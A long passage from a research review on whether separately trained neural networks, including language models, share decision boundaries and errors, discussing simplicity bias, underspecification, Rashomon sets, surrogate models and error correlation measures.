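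The theorem fixes the limit only for a given dataset, which explains why runs on the same data agree. A second sample has different nearest examples and therefore a different maximum-margin separator. For runs on different data to agree, the nearest examples must also lie in similar places.

Much less is certain for networks with several layers. Deep networks without nonlinear units have the same limit under the exponential loss, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. According to *Position* (2026), they saw the margin keep growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted all the training data. However, this margin is relative to the size of the weights, not a distance in input space. Soudry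 and colleagues point out that many different nonlinear networks can tie for the best solution, so some further tendency must determine which one training reaches.

It is also unclear how much this late phase matters in practice. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9% between the 400th and 4,000th pass through the data. Training also does not entirely remove the influence of a real network's starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds a weak trace of them in the outputs of trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

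### Simple functions first

Networks also have a simplicity bias, meaning that they usually fit their data with simple functions and learn these before more complicated ones. Hacohen and colleagues removed all nonlinear operations from an image network, which reduced its accuracy on photographs of small mammals from 56% to 43%. Here too, the full network first learned the images that the weaker one could learn.

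In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which input coordinates a network uses when any one of 50 is enough for perfect accuracy. On the first coordinate, a single cut separates the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test inputs and measured how well the trained network still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

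Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, and it persisted when the number of complex coordinates rose to 249. The networks could learn to use the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy without the simple one.

An image version of the experiment placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four modern architectures relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. In another experiment, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex coordinate could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still used the simple coordinate and stopped at about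 95% accuracy.

This is strong evidence for the view, at least on constructed data. The examples allowed at least 50 different perfect boundaries, and networks of quite different design learned the same one. But the result fits badly with the account based on margins. Combining all 50 coordinates would put the boundary much further from the data, and none of the networks learned to do this. This does not contradict Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which concerns linear models after very long training, but "widest margin" is evidently not a good general description of what networks learn.

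Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly synthetic data, where features are easier to define. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can list the features in ordinary photographs and rank them by simplicity, so it remains uncertain how extreme the bias is there.

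Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that this bias depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. They used a program to design new activation functions for particular datasets. For image classification, this brought almost no gain, and a search that started from the common ReLU ended at a smooth version already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more complex functions. The simplicity bias therefore results from particular design choices, and engineers can weaken it.

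Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions while keeping the task fixed. They trained ten-layer networks on seven-bit functions from 1,000 random starts, drawing the starting weights from either a narrow distribution or a wide one, which reduces the bias. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the 64 unseen inputs. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

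They explain this by counting functions. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit in their shortest description. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halves the chance that random weights produce a given function, so the two effects cancel and simple functions remain likely. In the other network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that training usually ended at one of them. The strong bias greatly narrowed the range of functions that training reached, but the network's 1,000 starts still led to many different ones.

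### Why very wide networks vary less

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. Each unit starts from its own random weights, and the output combines every unit's contribution. If the designers scale the network so that the output behaves like an average of these contributions, the random parts largely cancel. The variance of an average of N independent contributions is proportional to 1/N, so making a network four times as wide should halve the typical difference between two runs. In the limit of infinite width, the random start no longer affects the output.

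Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found this 1/N pattern in real networks. When each training image appeared only once, wide networks gave nearly the same scores on individual test images. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 came close to the infinite-width limit. ImageNet required a width of about 512, and a language-modelling task about 4,000. On the harder tasks, the networks diverged again as training continued. The consistency also depends on how the weights and step sizes change with width, and another well-known scaling did not produce it. Wide networks therefore approach a common function that depends partly on the training procedure. Wang, Siskind and Wang, in *Great Minds Think Alike* (2024), report a similar convergence with width in how strongly each pixel affects a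 network's score.

There is a rival explanation that does without inductive bias. Eaton and colleagues observe that the average of two networks with n units each is itself a network with 2n units, so it cannot have a lower error than the best network of that size. Write Rₙ for the lowest mean squared error that any network with n units can reach. Their identity for the average squared difference D between two models, given in the first section, then implies for two networks that both reach Rₙ:

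D ≤ 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ).

If doubling the network's size would reduce the error only from 0.100 to 0.099, D is at most 0.004. The two networks may have quite different weights and have been trained on different samples, but they agree because a larger network would have little less error than either.

This argument assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size for the whole distribution, which is hard to verify for a deep network. It also bounds only the difference between numerical outputs, so two networks can still label inputs near the boundary differently. Still, it means high agreement between large models is not evidence on its own that they share a bias toward certain functions.

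### Nearly linear models

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave almost linearly. If each number in an input changes by ε in the least favourable direction, a linear score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, changing each by 0.01, which is too little to see, moves the score by about 31 times the average absolute weight. If separately trained networks all approximate the same linear classifier, a perturbation that works on one should also work on the others.

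BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that some of this alignment arises very early in training. BenShmuel trained two networks to tell cats from dogs, starting from different random weights and using different batches of images. Before training, the directions in which a small change to an image most affected the networks' answers were almost at right angles, as expected of random directions. After one step with Adam, the angle was below 40°, although both networks' accuracy was still 50%, the level expected from guessing.

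Independently trained models probably learn similar boundaries because of how gradient descent changes the first layer. Each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of the input images, and photographs have a lot in common whatever they show. BenShmuel measured average angles of about 74° to 76° between the first-layer updates of two networks, compared with about 89° for unrelated vectors. This similarity is unrelated to what distinguishes cats from dogs. It was weaker with plain gradient descent than with Adam.

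The linear account is most useful for explaining what networks have in common. It does not explain the perturbations Nakkiran found that affect one network and almost no other, because those depend on irregularities that a shared linear approximation would leave out.

### The same photographs with different labels

If the learning method alone determined the boundary, two runs should agree however the examples are labelled. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Discovery* with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They divided the photographs into two classes in various ways. For each division, they trained two networks from different random starts on 45,000 photographs and measured their agreement on 5,000 others. All the networks fitted their training labels perfectly.

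| How the photographs got their labels | Agreement on new photographs |
|---|---|
| At random | close to 0.5, i.e. chance |
| Five of the ten object classes against the other five | about 0.85 |
| By an untrained network with random weights | about 0.85 |
| By whether one fixed pixel is greener than a threshold | about 0.98 |

When models are trained on random labels, their decision boundaries no longer agree, even though the photographs, architecture and training procedure stay the same. This refutes the strongest form of the view that the learning method determines the boundary. A weaker form, in which the method favors simple functions, is consistent with the result. No simple function fits 45,000 random labels, and a preference for simplicity does little to narrow down the enormous number of complex functions that fit them.

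The third row of the table supports this weaker form. An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, yet its labels produce as much agreement as human categories do. Different untrained networks also label the photographs similarly. Their average similarity was 0.68 after allowing for swapped class names, while unrelated labellings with equal-sized classes would score about 0.5. So part of the common preference is present in the architecture and its usual starting weights before training begins.

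Evidence on the order of learning is less consistent. Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when they shuffled the labels, but Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) found one in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*. Five networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images tended to memorise the same images first. Pliushch and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts an image only if all five networks get it right, and they attribute the order to properties of the images such as the strength of their edges. Their result is about memorising training images, so the networks could still agree only at chance level on new ones.

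Even with sensible labels, the same learning method gives very different levels of agreement on different tasks. *FlowGenesis* (2026) trained networks that adjust their own size during training. Networks that began at different sizes agreed on about 91% of test items in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 84% to 85% of news texts, and only 55% to 56.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 explains some of the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, networks that began at the same size agreed no more often than those that began at different sizes.

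### Whether learners and data are matched to each other

These results suggest an objection to both explanations. Researchers have spent decades keeping the designs that did well on photographs and discarding the rest, and Teney and colleagues conclude from their image experiments that this trial and error produced designs well suited to popular tasks. If so, models agree because the learner suits the data, and asking which of the two determines the boundary makes little sense. Mingard and colleagues add the theoretical point that every learner does equally badly on average across all possible target functions, so a simplicity bias helps only where the targets are simple.

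The best reply is the green-pixel experiment, which shows that high agreement does not require a history of tuning on natural categories. Nobody designed image networks to read the colour of one pixel, and a person looking at the two classes would see no pattern. The networks still agreed on 98% of new photographs and were 96% accurate. Replacing all the other pixels with noise hardly changed their accuracy, so they had found the actual rule. For high agreement, it is enough that the labels follow a rule of the kind the learner tends to find, whether or not the rule means anything to people.

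The reply answers the historical part of the objection, but agreement still depends on both the learner and the labels. It also does not show that different architectures tend to find the same rules. Atanov and colleagues tested whether the tasks that gave high agreement between two runs of ResNet-18 also did so for two runs of a simple fully connected network. The correlation was 0.8 across the human-labelled tasks, but it dropped to 0.17 when they added labellings that a search had selected for high agreement between ResNet-18s. Comparing two architectures only on human categories can therefore greatly overstate how similar they are in which tasks they learn consistently.

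## The case that data and queries leave much of the boundary undetermined

On the third view, high agreement in the sampled region is weak evidence of agreement in the rest of the input space, because many functions fit the data and which one a model learns is a matter of chance. Two models may agree on almost every test photograph while their boundaries run in unrelated directions a short distance away.

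### A weight that training never changes

A linear classifier with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show this. Suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example, so that the data vary only along x₁. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. For an example with score s,

change in w₂ = −(step size) × (slope of the loss at s) × x₂ = 0.

w₂ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. Two runs that start with w₂ at 0.5 and −0.5 can end with weights (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5). Both models compute 5x₁ for any input of the form (x₁, 0), so they agree on all the training data and on all test data of the same form. For the input (1, 20), one computes 5 + 10 = 15 and the other 5 − 10 = −5, so they give opposite labels.

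The angle between the two weight vectors is about 11 degrees, so by the θ/π rule the models disagree on about 6% of inputs drawn from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. If the standard deviation of x₂ is 20 times that of x₁, they disagree on about 70%.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the disagreement between the two runs. No example pulls w₂ away from zero, so it shrinks to zero in both runs and the boundaries coincide everywhere. The data still contain no information about x₂, so the training procedure determines w₂, as the previous section's view would predict.

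The example is consistent with Soudry and colleagues' theorem, by which the starting weights eventually become negligible, because this can take a very large number of steps. With the exponential loss averaged over examples at x₁ = ±1 and a step size of one, w₁ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. It reaches 5 after about 150 steps and 10 after about 22,000. The models agree on (1, 20) once w₁ exceeds 10, but they would need almost 500 million steps to agree on (1, 40).

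In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a version for neural networks. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its training inputs leave some input directions unused. Only the hidden layer's weights change in training. Each update to a unit is a combination of training inputs, so the part of its weights in the unused directions keeps its random initial value. If half of the units are active at some input and half of the directions are unused, the output's slope in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least √(1/8), or about 0.35.

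They also prove that a short step in an unused direction can reverse the label. That direction is a sum of the network's starting weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the same step to affect a network trained from a different seed. Leftover starting weights may therefore be one source of the perturbations Nakkiran found that affect only one network.

The proof about reversed labels needs far more unused directions than real images have. For a network with only ten hidden units, it requires more than 3,600 unused directions, but CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 input numbers and so at most 3,072 independent directions. No direction is entirely unused in photographs either. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 directions carry 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the remaining 5% still changes the weights along the other directions somewhat. Smaller starting weights or a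 penalty on large weights also reduce the effect.

### Many models with the same test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) measured underspecification, in which many models do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The spread in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but 2.4 points on pixelated versions. On average, two of the networks gave different labels to 16.0% of ordinary test images and to 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions. Since only the seed varied, these differences must come from chance. This is the most direct evidence in this section for the third view.

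Researchers call the near-equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it by a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε:

Rashomon set = all models f of the chosen type with error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε.

Discrepancy and ambiguity measure how much the members differ. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single member disagrees with the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one member disagrees with it. By the bound in the first section, the models' error rates limit discrepancy, but they do not similarly limit ambiguity. For example, if a hundred models each disagree with the reference on a different 1% of inputs, discrepancy is 1% and ambiguity is 100%.

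*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in training and finds ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy (a Rashomon set). On tabular data, shuffling the examples and dropout (switching off random units) produced the largest Rashomon sets, but larger sets did not necessarily have higher ambiguity. The number of similarly accurate models is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the boundary is undetermined.

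A Rashomon set for one dataset omits the variation that comes from changing the training data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that arbitrary decisions can also result from changes in that data or in the learning procedure.

### Two cues for the same classes

Even plentiful data can also leave the boundary undetermined if they contain more than one cue that is sufficient to separate the classes. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case from the handwritten 3s and 7s in MNIST. On the original digits, a linear and a quadratic model each exceeded 98% accuracy, and perturbations of length 4 transferred between them at a rate above 60%.

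They then allowed pixels to take negative values and altered two pixels, a and b, in the centre of each image. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product ab is negative for all 3s and positive for all 7s, and it predicts the class perfectly. A quadratic model's features include products of pairs of pixels, so it can use ab directly. A linear model can only add up weighted pixels, and no weighted sum of a and b separates the classes, so it still uses the shape of the digit.

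Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but no longer to the same ones. Ordinary perturbations of the digit changed the linear model's answer, and a change of sign in the centre changed the quadratic model's. Neither kind transferred, and changing both answers took both perturbations at once. (The paper describes flipping the signs of both centre pixels, but that would leave ab as it was. Flipping one is enough.)

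The experiment refutes the claim that two accurate but fragile models of the same task must share their weaknesses. It gives weaker support to the third view, because although the data allowed two quite different boundaries, the type of model determined which one was learned. Two quadratic models would presumably both rely on ab. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, networks of different designs all used the same cue because it was the simplest for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset has a cue like ab, which one kind of model learns easily and another cannot detect.

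### What queries can miss in the worst case

Jagielski and colleagues prove how badly a surrogate can fail when nothing is known about the original except its answers. Their construction begins with three ReLU units that all read the same input number x:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 × ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

T is zero when x is below a or above b, and rises to a peak halfway between them. Now give each of k inputs its own bump of this kind, scale every peak to 1, add the bumps, subtract k − 1, and pass the result through one more ReLU. Any k − 1 bumps add up to at most k − 1, so the output is positive only if all k inputs lie inside their intervals. (The scaling in the paper gives peaks of one half, and the output would then always be zero for k of 2 or more. Doubling it repairs the proof.)

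If each of k input features can take p values, the single positive output can occur at any of pᵏ combinations, so it affects a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the possible inputs. A query that returns zero rules out one combination, so in the worst case the search takes about pᵏ queries. Since an 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values, twelve bump units reading four pixels can restrict a positive output to one of 4.3 billion combinations.

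The proof that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard uses the same three units. It relies on the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. For the list 3, 5 and 9, the network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, that determine which numbers it adds up. The three units then produce a narrow bump that is nonzero only if the sum equals the target. If the target is 12, this network differs from one that always outputs zero at the input that selects 3 and 9. If the target is 10, no selection adds up to it, so the two networks are equivalent. A polynomial-time test for equivalence would therefore solve every subset-sum problem in polynomial time, which no known algorithm can do.

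The last of their hardness results comes from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019), which concerns networks with random weights whose units output only +1 or −1, according to the sign of their input. By the same geometry as in the first section, two inputs at angle θ get different signs from such a unit with probability θ/π, so the cosine between their outputs after one wide random layer is 1 − 2θ/π on average. If two inputs start with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, their cosine falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.34 after three and 0.015 after ten. By then they are almost at right angles, and the network's answer to one gives practically no information about its answer to the other.

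As depth grows, the correlation between the network and any fixed guess at its function shrinks exponentially. Das and colleagues conclude that statistical-query learners, which use only noisy averages over the data, cannot efficiently learn such networks when network depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. Standard analyses treat gradient descent as one of these learners. Jagielski and colleagues infer that most methods of training a surrogate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends Das and colleagues' lower bound to many other activation functions.

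### Why trained networks may escape these results

The hidden bump makes exact copying hard but barely affects fidelity. A surrogate that always outputs zero matches the four-pixel example on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs drawn uniformly at random. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce such a bump, because it would need examples inside the intervals to shape it. The bump would therefore matter mainly if someone had built it in deliberately.

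The result about random networks depends on the networks being very deep. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) proves that for any fixed depth and error, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn random networks with continuous activation functions, because low-degree polynomials approximate these networks well enough. This does not conflict with the earlier theorem, which lets the depth grow.

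Trained networks also differ from random ones. Random sign layers drive similar inputs apart, whereas a useful classifier has to give most similar photographs of a dog the same label. A sign unit behaves like a smooth unit with very large weights, and Mingard and colleagues found that a wide distribution of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Das and colleagues' networks are therefore far from the conditions in which people usually train. Gradient descent also found the original from a finite number of examples, so it can learn functions of that kind. This makes a good surrogate plausible, but training on different inputs may not produce the same function.

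### Surrogates that match the original but not each other

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how much surrogates of ordinary trained networks can vary. Three of their tasks use US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job, or lives at the same address as a year earlier. For each task, they trained one original, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and used a separate fifth of the data as queries. They trained surrogates of the same architecture by two methods, one with adaptively chosen queries.

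They then used dropout to make variants of each surrogate, switching off a random 1% to 10% of the trained network's units. They made 5,000 variants for each dropout rate. With adaptive queries, fidelity stayed above 0.91 on all three tasks. With the other method, it stayed above 0.94 on two tasks and mostly above 0.85 on income. Yet between 20% and 100% of individuals received conflicting predictions across the sampled variants. The next table gives the results for dropout rates of up to 3%, where the variants are closest to the surrogate.

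| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same address | 40–100% | close to 0% |

The pattern was similar in other tests. On chest X-rays, as the dropout rate increased, the surrogates' fidelity stayed at about 0.96 and discrepancy stayed below 4.4%, while ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70%. In a test with the language model BERT on the sentiment of financial news, fidelity never fell below 0.92, but ambiguity reached 87% at high dropout rates.

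The discrepancy figures are more informative than the ambiguity figures. On the income task, someone could pick a variant that decides up to a tenth of cases differently from the reference model, although overall fidelity barely reflects the difference. The ambiguity figures sound more dramatic than they are. On the address task, almost no variant differs noticeably from the reference, yet at some settings every individual gets a conflicting answer from at least one variant. This is arithmetically possible if each of the 5,000 variants changes the label of a different 0.02% of people. The result is still surprising, because one would expect the changes to fall repeatedly on the same people near the boundary.

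Ambiguity can only rise as the sample of variants grows. If a person's label changes in a share q of all variants, the chance that at least one of N variants changes it is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each variant independently has a 0.1% chance of giving a person a different answer from the usual one, the chance that at least one variant does so is 1% with 10 variants and 99.3% with 5,000. One such variant is enough to count the person as ambiguous, even though on average 999 in 1,000 variants give the same answer.

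The study also used only one original per dataset, so it doesn't show whether surrogates of another original would vary more or less. Its variants were made by applying dropout to a trained surrogate, without retraining. Baltz and colleagues argue that this produces only variants close to that surrogate, and so probably underestimates the variety of possible copies. That is plausible for surrogates trained from scratch, but dropout can also damage a network in ways that retraining would not. On the income task with fixed queries, fidelity fell visibly as the dropout rate increased, so some variants were worse copies.

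Retraining itself causes disagreement, at least between independent models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports that repeated runs of one network on CIFAR-10, each with about 91.7% accuracy, gave different labels to about 8% of test images. Even with the same starting weights and order of examples, two runs on graphics processors differed on 3.7% of images. This difference disappeared on ordinary processors, so it came from tiny variations in how the hardware carries out arithmetic.

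Ambiguity among trained models need not keep climbing towards 100% as more models are added. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), it levelled off after a small number of models on the census employment task. In another comparison, a small set came close to the ambiguity of about two million models. The variety came from changing both the data and the model's parameters, not from adding more models. A plot of ambiguity against the number of dropout variants would show whether Baltz and colleagues' figures level off too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also reports the share of model pairs that disagree about a person, whose expected value does not depend on the number of variants. For q = 0.1%, it is 0.2% with either 10 variants or 5,000.

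## Do independent models agree more than their accuracy requires?

Accurate models must agree on most inputs, so high agreement alone is weaker evidence that their boundaries are alike than shared mistakes are. If the data determine the boundary, two models should make many of the same mistakes, and changing the architecture should reduce the overlap no more than changing the random seed does. If the learning method determines it, the overlap should shrink as the methods grow more different. If much of the boundary is undetermined, even two runs of the same model should share few mistakes beyond chance where the data don't fix the boundary.

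### Image models and people

Geirhos and colleagues measured κ, the overlap in errors beyond chance, for 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used three sets of unusual test images: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports an average κ between networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on these sets, respectively. The highest value for any pair, 0.793 on the line drawings, came from two networks of different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. This value is probably too high, because it is the maximum over 120 pairs and is based on 160 images. Networks of the same family made more similar errors on average, but the difference was small compared with the overall overlap.

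On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks use very different strategies. They may be right, but the low κ is weaker evidence than it appears, because people and the ResNet-50 differed so much in accuracy. If the shape counts as the correct answer, the ResNet-50 was right on 18% of these images and people on about 78%, which limits κ between them to about 0.12. The observed 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. Ordinary photographs give a fairer test, because people and networks were both about 96% accurate on them. On those photographs, κ between networks and people fell as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose, although only two people took part.

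The training images also affect which errors a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of stylized images, whose texture doesn't indicate the class. As the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Part of this rise may reflect higher accuracy on shapes, which raises the maximum possible κ.

### Images that nearly every model gets right or wrong

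Meding and colleagues ran a more controlled test on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 and variants of it, mostly changing one thing at a time, such as the seed, the order of the images, the optimiser, the learning rate, the architecture or the training sample. κ was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to a DenseNet-121 lowered κ no more than a graphics processor's tiny arithmetic variations did. One would expect this if the data determine the boundary.

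Meding and colleagues nevertheless object to reading such κ values as a sign that models are alike. All 13 networks in this experiment were right on 48.2% of the test images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, so only the remaining 37.5% could reveal a difference between them. The pattern was similar for 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a model trained on pictures with captions. At least ten of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, called "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, called "impossible". After they removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, κ was much lower, and for many pairs of models it was close to zero.

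Some of this drop follows from the arithmetic. Take two of the ResNet-18 variants with 69% accuracy and a κ of 0.7. One is right and the other wrong on about 13% of all images. The removed images include none of these, so the same cases now make up 34% of the remaining test set. Accuracy on the remaining images is 56%, and independent errors would give a difference on 49% of them. Hence

κ = 1 − 0.34/0.49 ≈ 0.31.

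Removing images in this way can never raise κ for two equally accurate models. Meding and colleagues reply that κ does not have to fall, because two models could still agree on the remaining images. That is true of a particular pair, but it does not make the lower κ a better measure of how similar two models are.

The objection also doesn't account for the shared errors. If 13 networks with 69% accuracy erred independently on equally difficult images, the chance that all of them would miss a given image would be less than one in a million. All 13 actually missed about 7,000 of the 50,000 test images. A better conclusion is that the agreement is concentrated on roughly 60% of the images, where seed and architecture make little difference, although they matter a great deal on the rest.

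Several findings suggest that the images themselves cause the concentration. People who saw a trivial and an impossible image side by side could tell which was harder for networks 81% of the time. Impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an odd way. The pattern also appeared in an artificial dataset of pure noise, whose 100 classes differ only in noise strength. Neighbouring classes overlap more as the noise gets stronger, so any learner must make errors on the noisier classes.

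About 6% of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, so a network that identifies one of those images correctly is marked wrong. Meding and colleagues found that this explains only a small share of the impossible images. A more serious problem is that κ doesn't reflect which wrong label each network gives, so with 1,000 classes, some of the shared errors may hide differences between the boundaries.

Greater differences in training seem to reduce the overlap in models' errors. In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported that the more the training methods of two ImageNet models differ, the less correlated their errors are. Li and colleagues likewise found that perturbations transfer poorly between networks trained by different techniques. The constant κ of 0.7 is consistent with these results, because the ResNet-18 variants all learned from the same kind of labels by similar forms of gradient descent.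 For image models, then, the data explain most of the shared errors within one style of training, but the learning method matters more when the style changes.

### When disagreement equals test error

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues reported that two runs of the same network, trained on the same data with different seeds, often disagree on about the same share of test inputs as each run gets wrong. If this held in general, one could estimate a model's error without labeled test data by training it twice and measuring how often the two runs disagree.

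The reason becomes clear from imagining a very large number of runs. Let qₖ(x) be the share of runs that assign input x to class k. Two runs chosen at random both pick class k with probability qₖ(x)², and a single run is right with probability q_y(x), where y is the true class. Therefore

disagreement = 1 − average of Σₖ qₖ(x)²,

error = 1 − average of q_y(x).

The disagreement rate between two runs equals the error rate of a single run if the runs' votes are calibrated, meaning that when a share q of the runs votes for a class, that class is correct in a share q of such cases. Suppose that 80% of runs call each image in some group a cat and 20% call it a dog. Two runs agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of these images. If 80% of the images are cats and 20% are dogs, a single run is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so disagreement and error are both 32%. If only 60% are cats, a single run is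 right on 56%, so error rises to 44% while disagreement stays at 32%.

The rule nearly held for the CIFAR-10 runs in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, where disagreement was 7.96% and error was 8.3%. When the runs shared their starting weights, disagreement fell to 5.74%, but error stayed about the same, at 8.4%. The runs' votes had become more unanimous without becoming more accurate, so they were no longer calibrated. The rule also fails on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary test images, but networks of this type get about 24% wrong.

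Where the rule holds, it implies a large overlap in errors. Two CIFAR-10 networks with 8.3% error and 7.96% disagreement must both be wrong on at least 4.4% of the images (a κ of at least 0.48), whereas independent errors would coincide on only 0.7%. But about half of each network's errors may be unique to it. Only chance factors differ between the runs, so those errors occur where the data and the method leave the boundary undetermined.

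### Shared errors among language models

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same multiple-choice questions, which allows much larger comparisons. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
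|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second exceeded the random rate. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for some models having the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The measure has the form of κ but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. To calculate agreement on a question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy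 on both of their benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (hard questions in 14 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks).

Because the measure uses probabilities, it also depends on confidence. Two models that assign 40% to the right option on every ten-option question, and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, would score zero despite being identical. Better models might therefore look more similar because they are more confident. However, the trend persisted when Goel and colleagues used only the top answers, and also when they used ordinary κ, so confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

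Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that newer models also share errors on open-ended problems, which have no answer options. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the error correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% excludes the prediction. The excess suggests that every model fails on some problems, much like Meding and colleagues' impossible images.

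### Tempting answers and faulty questions

Random choice is a poor baseline for multiple-choice questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models with nothing else in common will still choose it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes many of these errors to attractive wrong options. Better models may also rule out implausible options more often, which would concentrate their remaining errors on the plausible ones.

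Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. An incorrect key would be a simple explanation for these cases. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their errors, so measured similarity would rise even if nothing else changed.

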